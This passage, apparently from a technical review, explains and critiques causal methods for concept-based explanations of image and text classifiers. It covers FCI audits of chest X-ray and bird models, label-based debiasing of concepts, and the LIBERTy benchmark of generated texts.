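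In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) similarly require, for causal explanations, that the unobserved influences on the concepts be independent of one another and that the concepts fully account for the classifier's behaviour. They train a second model to predict both the concepts and the classifier's score, following a causal graph, instead of generating images. They obtain their graphs with algorithms that infer arrows from data, and allow no arrow from the score to any concept, since a prediction can't cause the properties it is based on.

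Letting a language model choose the arrows is risky. One arrow in the attractiveness graph runs from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues doubt that gender directly affects how much people smile, but keep the arrow because social expectations could connect the two. If the correlation came from the selection of photographs instead, the arrow should be removed. An expert can correct such mistakes, as Bjøru and colleagues did for age and gender.

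The graph hardly affects most of the results, though. In the graph, grey hair, glasses and the various kinds of eyebrows and noses have no effects on other concepts, so their scores depend almost entirely on the generator. The graph makes a difference only for concepts such as Young and make-up, and for Young it changed the result for the group by just 0.006.

The generator is therefore the weaker part, and Bjøru and colleagues describe several ways it can mislead. CelebA divides people into young and old, so StarGAN tends to draw a typical member of one group or the other. If an analyst adds glasses to a photograph of someone at the upper end of "young", StarGAN may also make the person look younger. In other cases it could make the person look old enough to change the classifier's prediction. The explanation would then attribute the change to glasses when it came from age.

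Training the generator and the classifier on the same photographs creates another risk. Suppose grey-haired men in the dataset usually wear ties, and no concept represents ties. The classifier may learn to associate ties with age, and StarGAN may learn to add a tie whenever it adds grey hair. The analyst would then see a large effect of grey hair, with nothing to show that the tie contributed to it. Adding ties to the list of concepts would help, but only someone who already suspected that ties affected the result would do so.

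A control would reveal some of these errors. The analyst could use StarGAN to redraw each photograph with all its concepts unchanged and count how often the classifier's prediction changes anyway. These changes can't be effects of any concept. Comparing each altered photograph with the redrawn version, instead of the original, would remove side effects that occur in both, but not a tie that StarGAN adds only when it turns the hair grey.

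## Chest X-rays and birds: finding causes of the prediction when concepts are missing

An outside auditor may have a set of images, a list of the concepts in each one and the model's prediction for each, but no generator to redraw the images and no access to the model's internals. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) uses such data to work out which concepts affect the prediction and which only correlate with it. The main difficulty is that the list of concepts is seldom complete, and a missing concept can make a recorded one look influential. For example, if a model responds to ties that nobody recorded, and grey-haired men in the photographs tend to wear them, grey hair can seem to affect the prediction.

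### Concepts that share the target as a cause

Sani and colleagues assume an anticausal graph with the concepts in the middle:

y → z → x → ŷ

In chest X-rays, the concepts z are findings such as fluid, and they can affect one another. The model may respond to the pixels that show one concept and ignore those that show another. An ignored concept will usually still correlate with ŷ, because the disease causes both that concept and the signs the model uses. In the earlier example of a shadow and fluid, comparing patients with the same disease status removed this correlation.

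Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, turn that comparison into a test. If a feature still correlates with the prediction among cases with the same true label, they conclude that the network uses it. They tried this on images of either a box or a cross, with noise in every pixel. Seven small patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to distinguish the classes. They built the network so that it could detect only one small pattern, and could see which one it had learned.

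All seven patterns were almost perfectly correlated with the network's output (r² of at least 0.978). With the class held fixed, only the pattern that the network had learned was still significantly correlated with the output. Each pattern still varied within a class because the noise made it slightly brighter in some images than in others.

Reimers and colleagues also used 120 photographs to test a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Birdwatchers look for yellow patches near the eyes and white markings on the throat. Neither the size nor the colour of these areas was significantly related to the output once the species was fixed (p-values from 0.33 to 0.45), so they conclude that the classifier doesn't use them. The evidence for this is weak, because a test with so few photographs could easily miss a moderate effect. The test also can't detect a classifier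 that relies only on whether the markings are present, because presence hardly varies within a species.

The test assumes that the label is the only common cause of the feature and the prediction. This can be false if the concepts affect one another, as Sani and colleagues allow.

### Why confounding returns when concepts replace pixels

Nothing confounds the pixels and the prediction. Using the terms of *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Sani and colleagues say that the observational and causal classes are identical if the behaviour of interest is the prediction ŷ.

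They still prefer to explain predictions with concepts. Changing one background pixel rarely affects the prediction, but photographing the same object against a different background can change it completely. Concepts are also closer to what people can act on.

But people choose which concepts to record, and they may not know which ones matter. Someone who doesn't suspect that a model responds to lighting won't record it. If lighting also affects how visible a recorded concept is, it is a hidden common cause of that concept and ŷ. The target y can also be a hidden common cause. If the list of concepts were complete, comparing cases with the same recorded concepts would block all these paths, since everything that reaches the pixels from y would pass through a recorded concept. When concepts are missing, the auditor can't assume that this comparison is enough.

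Sani and colleagues show how a gap can distort Shapley values, even those that use the marginal averages defended by Janzing and colleagues. Suppose that y affects three concepts, that z₂ and z₃ also affect z₁, and that the prediction is

ŷ = μ₀z₁z₃ + μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂

When the list includes all three concepts, the Shapley value of z₁ is

φ₁ = ½μ₀(z₁E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃] + z₁z₃ − z₃E[Z₁]) + μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁])

If the list omits z₃, the analyst averages only over z₁ and z₂ and gets

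φ₁ = (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁)

When z₁ has its average value, the second formula always gives 0. The first gives −½μ₀ times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃. With μ₀ = 1 and a covariance of 1, the correct score is therefore −0.5.

The omission matters because of the product z₁z₃. Without that product, z₃ would affect the prediction only through z₁, and the two formulas would agree. A score of zero in one case doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, because in a linear model any feature at its average value gets a marginal Shapley value of zero, however heavily the model uses it. For most other values of z₁, the second formula gives a non-zero score, but that score is usually wrong.

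### The FCI algorithm

Sani and colleagues use Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that infers a causal graph from observed data. The PC algorithm, a simpler relative, assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. FCI allows for hidden ones, which is also why *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses it. In outline, it works as follows:

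1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, at first among all cases and then among cases that agree on one or more other variables. Delete the edge if any of these tests finds independence.
3. Find variables a and c that have no edge between them but each have an edge to b. If a and c were independent without holding b fixed, put an arrowhead at b on both edges.
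4. Derive further arrowheads and tails from those already in place.

An arrowhead at b means that b does not cause the variable at the other end. Step 3 is valid because a and c would be correlated if b caused either of them. They are not correlated, so b must be a collider.

All this relies on faithfulness, the assumption that independence in the data reflects a missing connection and not two effects that cancel out. The parcel scale from the earlier example violates this assumption because the offset's two effects on the prediction cancel, so FCI would find no connection between the offset and the prediction.

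Sani and colleagues run FCI on the recorded concepts and ŷ, without y. They add the background knowledge that ŷ causes no concept, since a model's output can't change what an image already shows. Every edge between a concept and ŷ therefore has an arrowhead at ŷ, and FCI only has to determine the mark at the concept's end.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z → ŷ | The concept causes the prediction, perhaps through other variables |
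| z ↔ ŷ | The concept does not cause the prediction, but a hidden variable affects both |
| z ∘→ ŷ | The concept may cause the prediction, but the correlation may also come from a hidden variable |
| No edge | The two are independent, at least among cases that agree on certain other variables |

A concept without an edge to ŷ can still affect it through another recorded concept. The graph also doesn't show effect sizes, so a concept with an arrow to ŷ could change nearly every prediction or very few.

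### The shapes simulation

To test the method where they knew the answer, Sani and colleagues generated images of circles, triangles and horizontal and vertical bars. The label y is 1 for 40% of the images. It affects the two kinds of bar, and the shapes also affect one another. Their equations give these probabilities:

| Shape | How often it appears |
|---|---|
| Circle | In 25% of images |
| Vertical bar | In 76% of images with y = 1 and 24% with y = 0 |
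| Horizontal bar, y = 1 | In 89% of images with a vertical bar and 26% of those without |
| Horizontal bar, y = 0 | In 62% of images with a vertical bar and 7% of those without |
| Triangle | In 82% of images with a circle and a horizontal bar, 55% with only the horizontal bar, 33% with only the circle and 12% with neither |

They trained a network on 2,500 images to detect the four shapes, then fitted a logistic regression on 20,000 images to predict y from the network's output. The regression gave large weights to horizontal bars (1.56) and vertical bars (1.28) and weights below 0.1 to circles and triangles. With these weights and an intercept of −1.83, the model predicts 1 exactly when both kinds of bar are present. The model was right for 77.89% of images.

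Triangles still correlate strongly with the prediction. According to the equations, 62% of images with a triangle get a positive prediction, compared with 22% of images without one. Drawing a triangle on an image would not change the prediction. They are correlated because horizontal bars make triangles more likely and also affect the prediction.

In this case, holding the label fixed does not help:

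| Images | Positive predictions with a triangle | Positive predictions without a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 22% |
| y = 1 | 83% | 52% |
| y = 0 | 35% | 8% |

The label is not the only common cause, because images with the same label may or may not have a horizontal bar. Reimers and colleagues' test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model uses triangles. Holding horizontal bars fixed as well would remove the correlation, but Sani and colleagues deliberately left them off the list of concepts, which an auditor might do by accident.

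They ran FCI on circles, triangles, vertical bars and ŷ. It correctly returned triangle ↔ ŷ, which one can derive by hand. Circles are independent of the prediction, although circles correlate with triangles and triangles correlate with the prediction. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would correlate with it too, because circles make triangles more likely. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at the triangle. The other arrowhead comes from the rule that ŷ causes no concept. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* (2025) explains a similar derivation for newcomers, using the orbits and colours of bodies beyond Neptune, but in that case both arrowheads come from the data.

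The auditor can also infer from the double-headed edge that something important is missing from the list. Vertical bars do affect the prediction, but FCI identified them only as a possible cause, because a hidden variable could also have produced the correlation.

The result for triangles depends on the circles being recorded. If the auditor had not recorded them, triangles, vertical bars and the prediction would all be correlated, leaving no independence for FCI to use. FCI would mark both triangles and vertical bars as possible causes. The method can therefore identify a confounded concept only if the data contain another variable that serves the same role as the circles.

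### The X-ray study

The chest X-rays came from ChestX-ray8, a public collection of 108,948 images from 32,217 patients. Sani and colleagues took the 120 images that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and drew 120 controls at random from images whose reports mentioned no findings. Their concepts were seven findings that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, infiltration, a mass, a nodule and air around the lung. ResNet18, a standard neural network, classified 74.55% of the 55 test images correctly.

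FCI's output can change with small changes in the data, so Sani and colleagues ran it on 100 resamples of the dataset, drawn with replacement, and counted how often each finding came out as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Collapsed tissue, infiltration and fluid did so most consistently. The researchers find this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia.

That is weak support for the claim that the network uses these findings. Doctors would associate them with pneumonia whichever signs the network used, and any reasonably accurate pneumonia model's predictions will correlate with them. The count also combines definite edges (z → ŷ) with uncertain ones (z ∘→ ŷ). If the network does not use a finding, but the finding correlates with the prediction through the disease, it would still get a high count unless another finding happened to expose the confounding.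 The edges from the three main findings were definite in the graphs from some resamples but not others.

The choice of controls makes the problem worse. The controls are images whose reports mention no findings, so all seven concepts should be absent from them, and every image with a finding comes from the pneumonia group. Many hospital patients with an enlarged heart or a nodule do not have pneumonia, but in this dataset either finding implies pneumonia and would therefore correlate with the output of any accurate classifier. Only the 120 pneumonia images can show whether the network responds to one finding more than another. FCI has additional edge types for selection effects, but Sani and colleagues treat them as irrelevant to their problem.

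The sample is also small. An accuracy of 74.55% on 55 images means 41 correct answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 62% and 84%. FCI's tests divide the images further, since they compare only cases with the same values of other findings. When a finding is rare, these tests will often miss a real effect, and FCI will delete the edge. FCI may therefore have found no stable edges from masses and nodules because these findings are rare.

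Resampling shows how much the graph depends on which images were drawn, but it adds no information about new patients. Repeated copies of an image also make chance associations look stronger. The paper does not specify whether the resamples came from all 240 images or only from the 55 test images. If they came from all 240, most predictions were for images the network had trained on, and these may match the labels much more closely than its predictions for new patients do. If they came from only the 55 test images, there were far too few images for tests on seven findings.

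Errors in the recorded findings cause another problem. Suppose the network responds to fluid, but the software missed some mentions of fluid in the reports. The actual presence of fluid then still varies somewhat when the recorded value is held fixed, so another finding that tends to occur with fluid can still correlate with the prediction.

### The bird study

The bird photographs came from a dataset of 11,788 images covering 200 categories, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image. Sani and colleagues combined many of the categories into nine groups, such as sparrows, gulls and woodpeckers, and discarded images from the larger groups until the sizes were roughly equal. They split the remaining 3,538 images into 2,489 for training, 520 for validation and 529 for testing. ResNet18 identified the correct group for 86.57% of the test images.

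They also merged the 312 attributes into 26, each with several possible values, and ran FCI on 50 resamples. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable causes or possible causes of the prediction. Wing colour and tail pattern were not stable.

For comparison, Sani and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same network. Both methods highlighted parts of the bird, but a highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered. FCI can distinguish the three because people recorded them as separate concepts.

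The bird study has nearly 15 times as many images as the X-ray study, but its tests also need more data. Most of the 26 attributes have five possible values. To test whether one of them is independent of the prediction while holding four others fixed, FCI must compare images within up to 5⁴ = 625 combinations of values. That leaves an average of fewer than six images per combination to fill a table of 45 cells (nine groups by five attribute values). Sani and colleagues never held more than four attributes fixed, to keep the computation manageable, so if an attribute is independent of ŷ only when five others are held fixed, its edge stays in the graph.

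The colour coding may also have affected the results. It put blue, yellow and red wings in one category, so a network that distinguished blue birds from red ones could appear to ignore wing colour. Treating the stable attributes as established causes would be misleading.

Editing the images would provide stronger evidence. Sani and colleagues mention a study that compared a commercial skin-cancer model's predictions on the same images with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly changed how likely the model was to predict cancer. They also describe a test in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When someone crudely lightened the skin in the picture, the label changed to "monocular". *OCCAM* (2026) automates this approach by removing one concept at a time from an image and recording how the prediction changes,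 which only requires being able to query the model. An auditor could use FCI to choose which concepts to test this way.

### Using the label to remove confounding from concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, study a different kind of confounding, between the recorded concepts and the image. They use concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation. If something in the background of a bird photograph affects both the pixels and the annotator's judgment, the model learns to encode information about the background in concepts that are supposed to describe the bird.

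One of their examples is a photograph of a pelagic cormorant. The colours of the surroundings and their reflections apparently misled the annotator, who was certain that the bird had a green back and a green upper tail. Both concepts scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the species averages are 0.12 and 0.07.

Let z be the recorded concept, d the part of it that depends on the label, and u the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that

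d = f₁(y) + noise

z = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

The term f₃(y) lets the label affect the image in ways that no concept captures, so the list of concepts need not be complete. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an extreme case of an incomplete list. If the output depends on whether the number of features present is odd, and each feature is present half the time independently of the others, then knowing all but one of the features doesn't help predict the output.

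The crucial assumption is that u is independent of y. Averaging the recorded concept over all cases with the same label then gives

E[z | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + E[noise]

The last two terms are the same for every label, so differences between the averages can come only from y. For the birds, the procedure is:

1. For each species, calculate the average score of every concept.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image, instead of the annotator's scores for that image.
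3. Train another network to predict the species from the predicted concepts.

To rank the concepts for a photograph, they subtract each concept's average prediction over all photographs.

The idea comes from instrumental variables, such as the email that encourages randomly chosen customers to try a feature. Here the label takes the place of the email, because it is related to the concept but not to the confounder. The analogy is incomplete because an instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment, whereas the label also affects the image directly, through f₃(y). The averages remove u, but one can't use them to measure how much a concept contributes to the image.

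### Results on simulated data and birds

In the simulated data, the label and the confounder are lists of 100 independent random numbers. Without the correction, the estimated concepts remained biased at every sample size. With it, the estimates were closer to the true values, and they became perfect as the sample grew if the label and the confounder affected the concepts along separate dimensions. Because the simulation generates the confounder independently of the label, it does not test what happens when the main assumption fails.

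Bahadori and Heckerman tested their method on the same bird dataset as Sani and colleagues, but with all 200 categories and all 312 attributes. For 112 attributes, a network could predict the annotators' scores more accurately from the image than from the species. The largest differences involved colours, which the surroundings could easily affect. They acknowledge that noise in the concepts is another possible explanation. Variation within a species is a third, since males and females often differ in colour and a network can see this in the image.

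| Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between concepts predicted from the image and from the species | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same for the concepts most affected by context | 0.283 | 0.389 |
| True species among the model's five best guesses | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The higher correlations are expected, because the correction trains the network to predict the species averages. The gain in accuracy is more informative. Bahadori and Heckerman also removed the concepts that each method ranked lowest and retrained the final network. Accuracy fell less, relative to its starting point, when they used the corrected ranking. This suggests that the ranking is good at identifying concepts that help predict the species.

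Whether it identifies what the network responded to in a photograph is less clear. The averages contain no information about an individual bird beyond its species. The best prediction of them from an image is

Σ P(y | x) E[z | y]

where the sum runs over the species. In other words, the network can work out the probable species by any means it likes and then report the concepts typical of that species. If it recognised an ivory gull by its beak, it would still report a back that isn't green, even if the back were out of view. In one of their photographs of this species, the annotator could not judge the colour and the score was 0.5. The corrected model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06. That is probably right about the bird, but it may have nothing to do with how the network recognised it.

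### When the label shares a cause with the confounder

If u and y are related, the average becomes

E[z | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u) | y] + E[noise]

The middle term now differs between labels, so it stays in the supposedly corrected concepts. Suppose 80% of cormorant photographs but only 10% of crow photographs show green water, and green water raises the annotators' score for a green back by 0.5 on average. The water adds 0.4 to the average score for cormorants and 0.05 to the average for crows. This difference of 0.35 comes entirely from the water, and collecting more photographs would not reduce it.

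Birds live in particular habitats, so some dependence of this kind is likely. The dependence is even clearer in the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues combined from two hospitals, because pneumonia was far more common at one than at the other. If each hospital's scans also made some finding easier or harder to see, averaging over patients with the same disease status would not remove all of the hospital's influence.

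### What each method assumes about the target

| Method | Needs the true label | Assumption about y |
|---|---|---|
| Reimers and colleagues | Yes | It is the only common cause of the concept and the prediction |
| Sani and colleagues | No | It causes the concepts and has no causes of its own in the graph |
| Bahadori and Heckerman | Yes, for training | It causes the concepts and is independent of the confounder |

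FCI itself doesn't depend on the assumption in the middle row. If a hospital affected both the disease and the scan, FCI would treat it as another hidden cause. Because FCI assumes so little, its answer is often only "possible cause". Sani and colleagues accept this, and note that knowledge about the application, for example that certain concepts can't affect one another, can make the graph more informative.

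An auditor who has the true labels could also include them in the analysis. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) runs FCI on annotated factors together with the target, though it aims to explain the target rather than a model's prediction. In the example of the shadow and the fluid, suppose the auditor recorded only fluid. From fluid and ŷ alone, the most FCI can conclude is fluid ∘→ ŷ. If the auditor added the disease status, FCI would find that fluid and ŷ are independent among patients with the same status, and would delete the edge.

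The label must then reflect the disease and not just the image. Suppose a radiologist writes "pneumonia" whenever a scan shows a shadow, fluid or both, that each sign appears independently in half the scans, and that the model responds only to the shadow. Over all scans, fluid is unrelated to the prediction. But among scans labelled "pneumonia", the model gives a positive prediction for half of those with fluid and all of those without, because a scan without fluid gets the label only if it shows a shadow. The recorded label is a collider, so holding it fixed creates a correlation between fluid and the prediction. The test by Reimers and colleagues would wrongly indicate that the model uses fluid. FCI would not make this mistake even with the label among its variables, because it also tests whether fluid and ŷ are related without holding anything fixed.

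## Generated texts with a known causal graph: testing concept explanations

Sani and colleagues could check their method on the shapes but not on the X-rays, because nobody knows which findings the X-ray network responds to. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make such a check possible for language in *LIBERTy*. They define a structural causal model, draw concept values from it and have a language model turn the values into a job application, an interview or a post on a medical forum. They can then change one concept, regenerate the text and see how a classifier's prediction changes. They score an explanation method by how closely it predicts this change.

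### The effect of a concept

Suppose a concept z, such as an applicant's education, changes from c to c′. The causal concept effect (CaCE), which came up earlier with youth as the concept, is

CaCE(c → c′) = E[ŷ | do(z = c′)] − E[ŷ | do(z = c)]

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) concerns a single text x. Let x′ be the counterfactual text, which would have resulted if the concept had been c′ and everything it does not affect had stayed the same. Then

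ICaCE(x, c → c′) = h(x′) − h(x)

If the model gives a probability for each of several classes, both effects have one entry per class. Unlike the probability of sufficiency, they include shifts in probability that don't change the predicted class.

Causal concept effects can differ greatly from a plain difference in mean predictions. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants have a degree, and that 80% of the graduates volunteer, compared with 20% of the others. A model scores applications 0.7 if they mention a degree and 0.3 if they don't, and does not use volunteering. Volunteers average 0.62, because 400 of the 500 volunteers have a degree, while the other applicants average 0.38. The plain difference is therefore 0.40 for a degree and 0.24 for volunteering. But adding volunteering to every application would not change any score, so the causal concept effect of volunteering is zero.

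A second model gives a score of 0.7 to volunteers and 0.3 to everyone else, and ignores degrees. The plain difference for a degree is again 0.24, but it may now be a real effect. If studying leads people to volunteer, giving everyone a degree instead of no one would raise the share of volunteers from 20% to 80%, which would raise the average score by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Quantity | Model that uses degrees | Model that uses volunteering |
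|---|---|---|
| Plain difference for a degree | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Effect of a degree, if it leads people to volunteer | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Effect of a degree, with volunteering held fixed | 0.40 | 0 |
| Plain difference for volunteering | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Effect of volunteering | 0 | 0.40 |

Individual effects vary around the average. Suppose 20% of people volunteer with or without a degree, 60% volunteer only if they have one, and 20% never volunteer. With the second model, a degree then raises the scores of the 60% by 0.4 and doesn't change the other scores.

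### Earlier ways of measuring the effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* introduced the measure for images in 2019. In its simplest experiment, each image contained one bar, and a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

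This measurement was exact because the researchers drew the bars themselves. For photographs they trained a generative model, which can pick up correlations of its own and add a car when asked for a bicycle. Their definition also assumes that one can change a concept without changing any others, as in the third row of the table above.

In 2020, few programs could rewrite a text so that only one concept changed, so *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) changed the network's internal representation of the text instead. Its main example tests whether a classifier that judges the sentiment of political news responds to the adjectives or to the politicians. Deleting a politician's name is not enough, because the rest of the article usually reveals who it is about. Feder and colleagues train a second copy of the language network to "forget" the concept while retaining others that correlate with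 it, then compare the classifier's outputs when it uses each copy. The method needs no rewritten texts, but researchers must use an assumed causal graph to decide which concepts to retain. It measures the effect of removing information about a concept, which may differ from the effect of changing the concept's value.

Gao and Chen (2024) report in *MCCE* that CEBaB (Abraham et al., 2022) began with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and grew to 15,089 texts as human editors changed what the reviews said about food, service, noise or ambiance. The difference between a classifier's predictions for a review and its edited version is an estimate of the individual effect. Judged against these estimates, many popular explanation methods did no better than a simple comparison with another review that had the required concept values.

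Gao and Chen used CEBaB to study missing concepts, which Sani and colleagues also studied. They hid one or two of the four concepts from a simple method that predicts the classifier's output from the recorded concepts. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, the method's average error was 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two. Gao and Chen's method adds artificial concepts, which it extracts from the text and makes uncorrelated with the recorded ones. Its average error was 0.99 with one concept hidden and 1.02 with two.

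CEBaB's limits led Toker and colleagues to build a new benchmark. Its reviews are short, and none of its four concepts affects another. The edited reviews also reflect an editor's idea of a minimal change, whereas a diner who had enjoyed the food might have written a completely different review.

### Ratings from authors and ratings from readers

Whether a text causes its label depends on how someone collected the data. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* gives a rule for deciding: if the text or the label came first and someone produced the other from it, the earlier one is the cause. For example, intent causes the text if writers state their intent before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read the text and label its intent. The direction can also differ between datasets for the same task. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a passage they already had,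 so the answer came before the question. For Natural Questions, the questions were search queries, and the answers came later.

The paper classifies predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion leads to the review. That is right if the target is the reviewer's opinion or a rating the reviewer chose before writing. In CEBaB, however, crowd workers supplied the star ratings after reading the texts, so by the same rule the text causes the label.

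Suppose a diner gives a restaurant two stars and writes that the soup was cold. An editor changes "cold" to "delicious", and the model's predicted rating rises from two stars to four. The prediction no longer matches the diner's own rating, which is still two, but it may well match the rating a reader would give after seeing only the edited review.

| Intervention | Prediction ŷ | Author's rating | Reader's label |
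|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the finished review | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
| Serving the diner better soup | Can change, through the review | Can change | Can change, through the review |

The author's rating is thus like the disease behind a scan, and the reader's label is like a dermatologist's verdict on a photograph. The edit changes the prediction by the same two stars whether the author or a reader supplied the rating. The source of the rating matters only for judging whether the model was right to respond to the edit.

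### A graph for job applications

One of LIBERTy's three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants, and the target y is the applicant's quality: not recommended, potential hire or recommended. Gender, race and age have no causes in the graph. They affect education, which in turn affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. Quality depends directly on education, experience, volunteering and certificates, and does not affect the text:

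y ← z → x → ŷ

Each concept is a whole number that comes from an equation with a random noise term. For example, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

with results outside the range moved to the nearest permitted value. To find a counterfactual, the program keeps every noise term, changes one concept and recomputes everything downstream.

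Take a Black woman in the middle age group, with race = 0, age = 1 and gender = 0, and suppose her noise terms are those in the table. Changing her gender to male (1) has the following results:

| Variable | Equation before rounding | Noise | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 (race + age + gender) + noise | 0 | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 education + 0.25 age + noise | 0.2 | 0.45, low | 0.90, medium |
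| Experience | 0.5 age + 0.3 education + noise | 0.3 | 0.80, 6–10 years | 1.10, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 education + 0.3 status + noise | −0.3 | −0.30, no | 0.20, no |
| Certificates | 0.15 (education + experience) + noise | 0.25 | 0.40, no | 0.55, yes |
| Quality | 0.3 (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.30, not recommended | 0.90, potential hire |

Gender does not appear in the equation for quality, but it affects quality through education and certificates. The equations are not meant to describe real applicants. For example, they treat race as a number from 0 to 3, so education tends to rise from Black to Hispanic to White to Asian applicants. Toker and colleagues argue that this lack of realism does no harm, because the benchmark measures effects on a classifier, which can respond to invented patterns as well as real ones.

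GPT-4o then writes the two statements. It receives the concept values, a template and a persona, but not the graph. The templates are outlines of real personal statements with the specific details removed. A persona describes a person's motives, skills and family life. One persona, for example, describes an applicant who paused a family dinner to explain a marketing test. Both statements in a pair use the same template and persona, which keeps their stories similar.

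GPT-4o normally chooses its words partly at random. Toker and colleagues switch this off, so the same instructions always produce the same text. Otherwise the two texts could differ by chance in ways nobody had recorded or could hold fixed.

### Datasets, models and explanation methods

| Dataset | Target | Position of the target | Test pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Quality of the applicant | Shares causes with the text | 998 | 313 words |
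| Interviews with nurses | No violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence | Shares causes with the text | 1,317 | 351 words |
| Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Causes the symptoms in the text | 932 | 311 words |

For each dataset, Toker and colleagues used about 1,500 texts for the classifiers and 500 for the explanation methods. They trained three small language models, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, to predict the target, and gave two larger ones, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

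The explanation methods estimate the change in the prediction without seeing the counterfactual text. They belong to four families:

- Counterfactual generation asks another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text so that the concept changes.
- Matching looks for the three most similar texts that have the new concept value, and uses the model's predictions for them.
- Concept erasure removes information about a concept from the model's internal representation. The method tested, LEACE, removes whatever a linear model could recover.
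- Concept attribution divides credit among concepts. The method tested, ConceptShap, calculates Shapley values for TCAV's concept directions.

Toker and colleagues score a method in two ways. The error distance measures how far its estimate is from the true individual effect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect. Suppose a master's degree raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.3, and volunteering raises it by 0.1. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 are in the right order, even though they are further from the true effects overall than estimates of 0.15 and 0.2, which are in the wrong order.

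### Results for the explanation methods

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with DeBERTa trained to predict the target | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted values of all concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with DeBERTa before this training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
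| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

These are averages over the datasets and models. The best method matches texts by the features that a trained DeBERTa uses to predict the target. DeBERTa is also one of the explained models, and the method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o's predictions on job applications, Gemini's edits had a smaller error than this matching (0.43 against 0.50). The average ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing a method for explaining a large model.

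When ranking concepts by overall importance, ConceptShap ordered only 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. Guessing would get about half right. The TCAV directions may partly explain this, given how TCAV scored the coloured bars.

Matching on all the other concepts leaves out any effect that passes through them, and better data would not fix this. Controlling for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls has the same problem. The true effects in LIBERTy include these indirect effects, so in the job applications, matching misses all of the effect that gender has through education.

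On LIBERTy, matching gave better explanations than counterfactual edits by a language model. Gat and colleagues had found the opposite on CEBaB in 2023. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit as people do. On LIBERTy, an editor has to anticipate how changing one concept affects others in the causal graph. Toker and colleagues told Gemini which concepts might change as a result, but not how.

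This explanation fits the job applications and interviews better than the medical posts. In the medical graph, the only symptoms that affect another symptom are light sensitivity and nasal congestion, which both affect headache, so Gemini had few knock-on changes to predict. Yet its edits did worst on these posts, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Part of the error must have another source, perhaps differences in wording, since Gemini revises the existing post while GPT-4o writes the counterfactual post from scratch.

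The two benchmarks also estimate different effects. A minimal edit, as in CEBaB, suits someone who wants to know what happens if an applicant replaces "woman" with "man" in a finished statement. LIBERTy estimates what would have happened if the applicant had been a man from the start, with his education recomputed from the equations.

### Comparing effects on the prediction with effects on the target

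Because the equations include the target, Toker and colleagues can also compute how much each concept affects y. They add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and compare it with the same score for the model's predictions. The results for job applications are:

| Concept | Effect on quality | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
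| Education | 1.357 | 1.297 | 1.143 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.355 |
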